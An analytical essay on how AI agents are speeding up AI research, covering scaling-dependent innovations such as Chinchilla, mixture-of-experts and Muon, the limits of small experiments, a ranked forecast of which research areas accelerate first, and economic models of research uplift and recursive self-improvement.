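In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used small runs to estimate how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. They concluded that model size should grow much faster than the dataset. In 2022, the Chinchilla study found that the two should grow in equal proportion.

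The formula of Gundlach and colleagues gives a multiplier for switching to the new rule of about 1.01 at 10^19 operations, 1.2 at 10^20 and 3.4 at 10^22. A direct comparison in a seven-hour run would therefore have shown almost no gain. The Chinchilla researchers fitted trends to many runs, which together would take about 73,000 H100-hours. They then trained a model with 70 billion parameters, which beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of computing, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Training that model took about 6 × 10^23 operations, using the usual estimates of 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter for each token. This is nearly six times Barnett's figure for the discovery, so that figure evidently excludes the model's training.

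A **mixture-of-experts** model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The idea had worked in smaller models years before DeepSeek's version, so the table's figure is the cost of a major refinement.

Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts models differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a fixed multiplier of 2. Forethought cites one study that found a multiplier of 7 at 10^22 operations and another that found 20 at 10^20, and in both the multiplier grew with compute. If those studies are right, even more of past progress depended on scale. Any of these gains should be visible with 10^20 operations, or about 70 H100-hours. But small tests can't show whether the experts will run efficiently across a large cluster, which must have enough memory to hold them all and fast connections between GPUs.

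The Muon optimiser came from 25-minute runs in the NanoGPT speedrun, and METR notes that it was later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. It is the clearest case of a discovery from small experiments being used in frontier models, but researchers disagree about how much of its advantage remains in large models.

**Reinforcement learning for reasoning.** DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a score of 79.8% for the finished model, which had further training.

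Large-scale reinforcement learning worked less well on a smaller model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that it took a 32-billion-parameter model to 47.0%, while training the same model on the large model's outputs took it to 72.6%. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, partly because a model needs some successes to learn from, but finds no conclusive evidence. DeepSeek also tried two other approaches that failed.

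### When an optimiser's advantage shrinks

Some gains get smaller as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers, tuning each carefully. Muon's speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Lion's small disadvantage against AdamW also widened in larger models.

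The simple formula gives a similar answer. If data grows in proportion to model size, going from 0.13 to 1.2 billion parameters takes about 85 times as much computing. A fall in the multiplier from 1.4 to 1.1 over that range implies a *γ* of about −0.05. Continuing the trend to 7 billion parameters gives a multiplier of about 0.9.

A poorly tuned baseline can make a new optimiser look much better than it is. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made training twice as fast. Many of the twofold speedups reported for new optimisers therefore reflected a weak baseline.

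Poor tuning can also hide a real advantage. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by rule as their models grew. Muon then kept a multiplier of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but under the wrong rule its advantage quickly vanished. Small errors matter because

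*relative change in computing ≈ relative change in loss ÷ α*

With an *α* of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss looks like a 40% difference in computing.

Other comparisons fall between these two. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW in models with 100 million to 4 billion parameters. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), Muon's lead in loss was 0.057 at 124 million parameters, 0.042 at 350 million and 0.041 at 760 million. The stated errors on the individual losses, 0.004 to 0.012, are small enough to show that Muon was better at every size but too large to show whether its lead was shrinking.

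The answer also depends on whether model size or data per parameter increases. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of optimisers like Muon falls with model size but rises with data per parameter. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) therefore argues against formulas that combine model size and data into a single compute figure, as the simple model here does.

People may also be able to repair an optimiser whose advantage fades at larger scales, which is a reason not to give up on an idea because its first version scales badly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes a modified Muon that sped up training by 20–30% at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion parameters, the modified version's loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

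Even a large pretraining run may not show which optimiser will produce the better model after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. This reversal happened with less data per parameter in larger models. An agent that selects optimisers by pretraining loss could therefore make the fine-tuned model worse.

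### Can a series of small runs replace a large one?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that innovations that depend on scale are hard to identify early, because they may look modest or harmful in small models. Forethought adds that larger experiments make these innovations easier to spot, so researchers with more computing power need less skill to recognise a promising idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no further benefit until there is enough computing power to use them. Small experiments would then produce ideas that nobody could yet use or recognise.

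In small experiments, researchers can look for a trend instead of a large gain. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an older type of GPU, and this was enough to show that the Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's. They already knew which architecture to test, but an agent could test its own candidates the same way.

An agent could make 12 runs of each version at 10^17 operations, three at 10^18 and two at 10^19. This would take about 34 H100-hours and cost about $100 at $3 an hour, compared with $5 for the smallest size alone. With a *γ* of 0.1, the multiplier would rise from 1.02 at the smallest size to 1.62 at the largest, an increase that is easy to distinguish from noise. But the agent would have to adjust each method's settings at every size and keep ideas that gain almost nothing at first, which a loop that keeps only new best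 scores usually discards.

Trends from small runs can still be wrong. The faulty scaling rule of 2020 came from a series of small runs. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the models, some parameters that were not counted, and a warm-up period that was the same length for every model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling estimates hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable.

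Reinforcement learning is harder to extrapolate because its gains level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the success rate as

*R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)*

where *R₀* is the starting rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C_mid* is the computing at which half of the gain has arrived, and *B* sets how sharply the curve rises. Take two invented recipes that both start at 20% and have a *B* of 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 80% and gets halfway after 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours the first leads by 40% to 35%, but after 10,000 the second leads by 66% to 56%.

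An agent therefore has to estimate the ceiling, which takes long runs. The study's curve fits generally began only after about 1,500 GPU-hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that predictions were highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the compute used for the fit, but less reliable in coding and planning. Doubling the compute is a much smaller step than going from a small experiment to a frontier run.

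Small runs are more reliable for deciding what to test next than for predicting how large a gain will be. They would have been enough to find the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with most of the progress they measured. Using an earlier version of those estimates, Forethought calculates that algorithms improved 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 even for training runs fixed at 10^18 operations, almost entirely because of the Transformer. It calculates a 21,400-fold improvement when budgets grow as they actually did. An agent limited to 10^18-operation runs, which take 42 minutes on one H100, could have seen a very large gain, but someone would still have had to pay for much larger models to get the rest.

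## Which kinds of software progress should speed up first

Automation is unlikely to speed up all areas of AI research together, because testing an idea costs much more in some areas than in others. An area should speed up early if experiments are cheap and quick, the goal is clear, and the work needs little unwritten knowledge. Whether a gain matters for frontier models depends on how well it carries over to them.

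### A ranked forecast

The table lists five areas in the order they should speed up. Ratings marked E rest on evidence, and those marked I are inferences.

| Area | Cost of one experiment | Latency | Specification | Need for context | Transfer to large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Kernels and inference | Very low (E) | Seconds to minutes (E) | Clear, with strict tests (E) | Low for one kernel (E), high for serving software (I) | Direct, but diluted (E) |
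| 2. Small-model training recipes | Low (E) | Minutes to an hour (E) | Clear (E) | Low (E) | Mixed (E) |
| 3. Post-training | Medium (E) | Half an hour to ten hours on small models (E) | Clear for one benchmark (E), loose for a whole assistant (I) | Medium (I) | Good for models a few times larger (E), doubtful beyond that (I) |
| 4. Data pipelines | Medium (E) | Hours (I) | Partly clear (I) | High (I) | Uncertain (E) |
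| 5. Frontier pretraining | Up to millions of dollars (E) | Weeks (I) | Clear for loss (E), loose for usefulness (I) | High (I) | Already at full scale |

Cost and latency count most in this ranking because they limit how many ideas an agent can test. Specification comes next, since quick tests help little if the agent can't tell whether an idea worked. The top two places and the last are fairly secure, but post-training and data could easily swap places because most of the ratings for data are guesses.

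*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reaches a similar order from first principles. It predicts bigger gains where checking a result takes few resources, as in inference or elicitation (getting more out of a finished model), than in architecture, where checking takes many. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes an inference example from OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check. The speculator made text generation more than 15% more efficient.

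The ranking is weakest on serving software. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only a quarter of these tasks, so this part of inference probably belongs nearer to post-training in the order.

An area that speeds up early may still contribute little. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the hardware's limit can become at most twice as fast, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude.

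### How a slow part limits the whole

Amdahl's law, which gave the saving from a faster kernel, also applies to research that consists of steps in series:

*total speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)*

Here *f* is the share of the original time spent on the step that sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that step became. Suppose a ten-week project consists of four weeks of coding and analysis and six weeks of waiting for experiments. If agents make the coding and analysis ten times faster, the whole project becomes 1.56 times faster. Even if coding and analysis took no time, the project would be only 1.67 times faster. Halving the wait alone would make it 1.43 times faster.

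*My picture of the present in AI* estimates a similar loss at AI companies, with engineering sped up 1.6 times but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of the relevant labour, and research also needs computing power for experiments. These figures would fit the series formula if engineering took 35–44% of the time.

Separate areas of research can advance in parallel. Their contributions to the overall rate of progress then add up:

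*pace of progress = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + …*

Each *w* is an area's share of progress before automation, and each *s* is its speedup. The following numbers are invented:

| Area | Share of earlier progress | Speedup | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels and inference | 10% | 5× | 0.50 |
| Small-model recipes | 10% | 4× | 0.40 |
| Post-training | 25% | 2× | 0.50 |
| Data pipelines | 25% | 1.5× | 0.38 |
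| Frontier pretraining | 30% | 1.2× | 0.36 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.14 |

Progress more than doubles, even though the area with the largest share has barely sped up. If kernels and inference then can't be improved any further, they stop contributing and the total falls to 1.64.

The choice of formula matters most when one area gets far ahead. If work on kernels and inference became 50 times faster, the weighted sum would rise to 6.6. If the same five areas were steps in series, with the same percentages as shares of time, the overall speedup would be only 1.76.

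Areas that start out separate can also come to limit each other. Suppose running a model takes two operations that cost $50 each. Making one of them ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 to $55, but making it a hundred times cheaper only cuts it to $50.50. Further progress then has to come from the other operation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a "growth spurt", an acceleration that stalls unless AI also starts to improve the limiting part.

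### From doubled progress to a labour uplift

These formulas calculate the speedup of the whole from the speedup of one part. Cotra works in the other direction, starting from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before and asking how much AI must be speeding up the researchers.

She treats a model's capability as depending on effective compute, the product of training compute and the compute multipliers that researchers discover. Growth in effective compute therefore has two sources, and AI has sped up only one of them. If growth in training compute stays the same, doubling the total requires

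*speedup in software progress = 2 + (growth from training compute ÷ growth from software)*

with growth measured in logarithms. The answer is 3 if the two sources used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if software contributed two thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens this to 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the speedup is and how much of it comes from AI.

Published growth rates give similar answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites growth in training compute of four to five times a year. It also cites estimates that software improves threefold a year in pretraining and tenfold a year across all stages. The formula gives about 3.4 with the slower software growth and 2.7 with the faster.

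Cotra's next step is to assume that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

*software progress = labour^½ × experiment compute^½*

If experiment compute doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in software progress. A speedup of 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

She then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, she thinks the uplift needed may be about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. She defines an uplift of 10 as researchers thinking, reading, typing and doing everything else ten times as fast, which would be worth much more than having ten times as many people.

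### Do labour and computing matter equally?

If labour has an exponent of *a* instead of one half, the calculation becomes

*labour uplift = (speedup in software progress)^(1 ÷ a)*

The answer is sensitive to that exponent:

| Labour exponent | Uplift if software progress doubles | Uplift if software progress triples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 8× | 27× |
| 0.50 (Cotra) | 4× | 9× |
| 0.55 | 3.5× | 7.4× |
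| 0.70 | 2.7× | 4.8× |

Spending gives one clue to the right value, because in this kind of model a company that spends efficiently devotes a share of its budget to each input equal to that input's exponent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models, which would point to the top row. But the estimate predates heavy use of agents, and money spent running them now also buys research labour. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An exponent of one half is therefore reasonable, but nobody has measured it well.

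Cotra's formula also assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing. That assumption fails if research needs both in roughly fixed proportions. In one such model, the series formula with *f* set to one half, ten times the labour with the same computing makes progress 1.8 times faster, and no amount of labour can make it twice as fast.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tested which description fits, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of the model suggested that labour can replace computing, and the other suggested that both are needed together, so it is still unclear whether Cotra's formula is the right kind.

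Experiment compute may not have stayed the same, either. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. He uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, and assumes that Anthropic increased compute in line with the uplift from AI. Under these assumptions, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. The labour uplift would also be much smaller, because doing 2 to 3 times as much research with 2 to 3 times as much compute takes only 2 to 3 times the labour.

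Tadepalli shows what Anthropic had reason to do but doesn't establish what it did. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is a separate quantity. Anthropic has begun publishing a measure of how it allocates compute, which could help settle the question.

Redwood Research estimates that a fourfold labour speedup would make AI progress 1.75 times faster. An exponent of 0.55 gives almost the same answer if software accounts for two thirds of progress. The bigger disagreement is about the size of the uplift, which Redwood put at only about 1.55 times when staff were reporting a fourfold uplift.

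### Three forecasts for 2027

**Research areas with cheap experiments should improve quickly until agents run out of improvements they can find**, if agents remain good at recombining known ideas and poor at finding new ones. This forecast extends the model in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) from one piece of software to whole areas of research. It assumes only that these areas have limited room for improvement and that agents can find only some of the improvements. It needs no separate reason for expensive research to stay slow. The gains of METR's speedrun agents fit this pattern, levelling off well before the agents' budgets ran out. In 2027, kernels and small training recipes should improve quickly at first and then more slowly.

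**Agents can make expensive experiments more productive without shortening them.** Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes 100 large training runs a year. Twenty fail for technical reasons, and a tenth of the rest produce a useful improvement, for eight improvements in total. If agents cut the technical failures to five and help people choose better ideas, so that 15% of the remaining runs produce an improvement, the same 100 runs produce about 14. Progress becomes almost 1.8 times faster with no extra computing.

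Agents may already be good enough to help with that choice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that when Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The paper also notes that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but pass few tests of complex debugging. If this forecast is right, large runs in 2027 should fail less often and yield more per GPU-hour, while people still set most of the goals.

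**Better models could soon remove the distinction.** A model that could set its own goals, work for weeks and judge from small runs what will work in large ones would no longer need people to prepare each task. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this could happen within about a year, and points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

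Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. There are also too few automation figures to support a precise date. An S-shaped curve through the shares of research that Claude led in February (1%) and August (26%) would pass 90% by February 2027, well ahead of Todd's forecast.

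The three forecasts differ most in what they predict for expensive research. The entries below are inferences from the arguments:

| Forecast | Cheap areas in 2027 | Frontier pretraining in 2027 | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap areas run out | Fast gains, then a slowdown | Little change | Falls back below 2× |
| Agents lift expensive research | Steady gains | More useful results per run | Stays near 2×, limited by computing |
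| Better models remove the distinction | Fast gains | Agents' ideas succeed nearly as often as in cheap areas | Rises well above 2× |

### Has the rate of discovery risen?

In its August review, METR looked for changes around January 2026 in how often people and AI systems make public discoveries. It found a sharp acceleration in cybersecurity, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear change in optimisation.

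Disclosures of software vulnerabilities have risen sharply in 2026. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. OpenSSL, an encryption library, had 6 in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Many of the new finds are minor, and 22 of curl's 36 were rated low severity. One database recorded 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited.

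In mathematics, monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July. More papers need not mean more discoveries, but AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists. The evidence has become much stronger since the review, as OpenAI posted manuscripts in October with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*).

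METR's optimisation data covered seven problems, including the NanoGPT speedrun, an image-classification speedrun, a chess engine and software for planning problems. AI had set records in both speedruns, but the improvements were not unusually large. The chess engine, Stockfish, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration.

This is a problem for the ranked forecast, because most of these tasks have clear scores and cheap tests. METR suggests four possible explanations: people may spend less on AI for optimisation than for security, the problems may be harder for AI, companies may keep their discoveries secret, or the data may be poor. Secrecy is plausible for AI research, since Anthropic limits how much its public Fable 5 model will help with developing frontier models. Another likely reason is that people had already done more work on the optimisation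 problems. Stockfish's developers have been refining one program for years, while security researchers can use an agent to search thousands of programs that nobody has searched thoroughly.

One of the seven series, the matrix-multiplication exponent, has since fallen sharply. It measures how fast the work of multiplying very large matrices grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.3713. OpenAI's AI-generated results in October and November then lowered it to 2.25 and proved that it can go no lower, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. That drop is about 50 times the previous six combined.

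The matrix result suggests that agents can do more than complete work that people have nearly finished. It only partly supports the forecast that better models will remove the distinction, because a computer can check a proof with little compute, and no such check exists for a frontier pretraining method. The public record can't show whether agents speed up expensive research, since most of that work happens inside companies.

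### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, the pace need not keep rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out when better AI would speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing. Three effects multiply together:

*return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1*

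The paper sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. It estimates that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, its measure of capability. Each further doubling takes about twice the research effort, so to maintain the pace, a 4.5-point gain in capability has to double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

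The paper's estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and a fourfold uplift over 16 points is about 9% per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true average was probably lower. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so the average may understate what the latest models add.

The paper recommends randomised trials to measure how much more productive a better model makes researchers. METR's pilot, in which people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, is a small step towards this. Even if the whole speedup carried over to research effort, it would meet the 15% threshold only if the two models were less than about four points apart. Some of the speedup probably wouldn't carry over, because the pilot covered one well-specified task and research also needs computing power.

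Self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms could also be limited to tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, while abilities that are harder to measure improve at the old rate. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists consider this possibility and shortages of data, computing and experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
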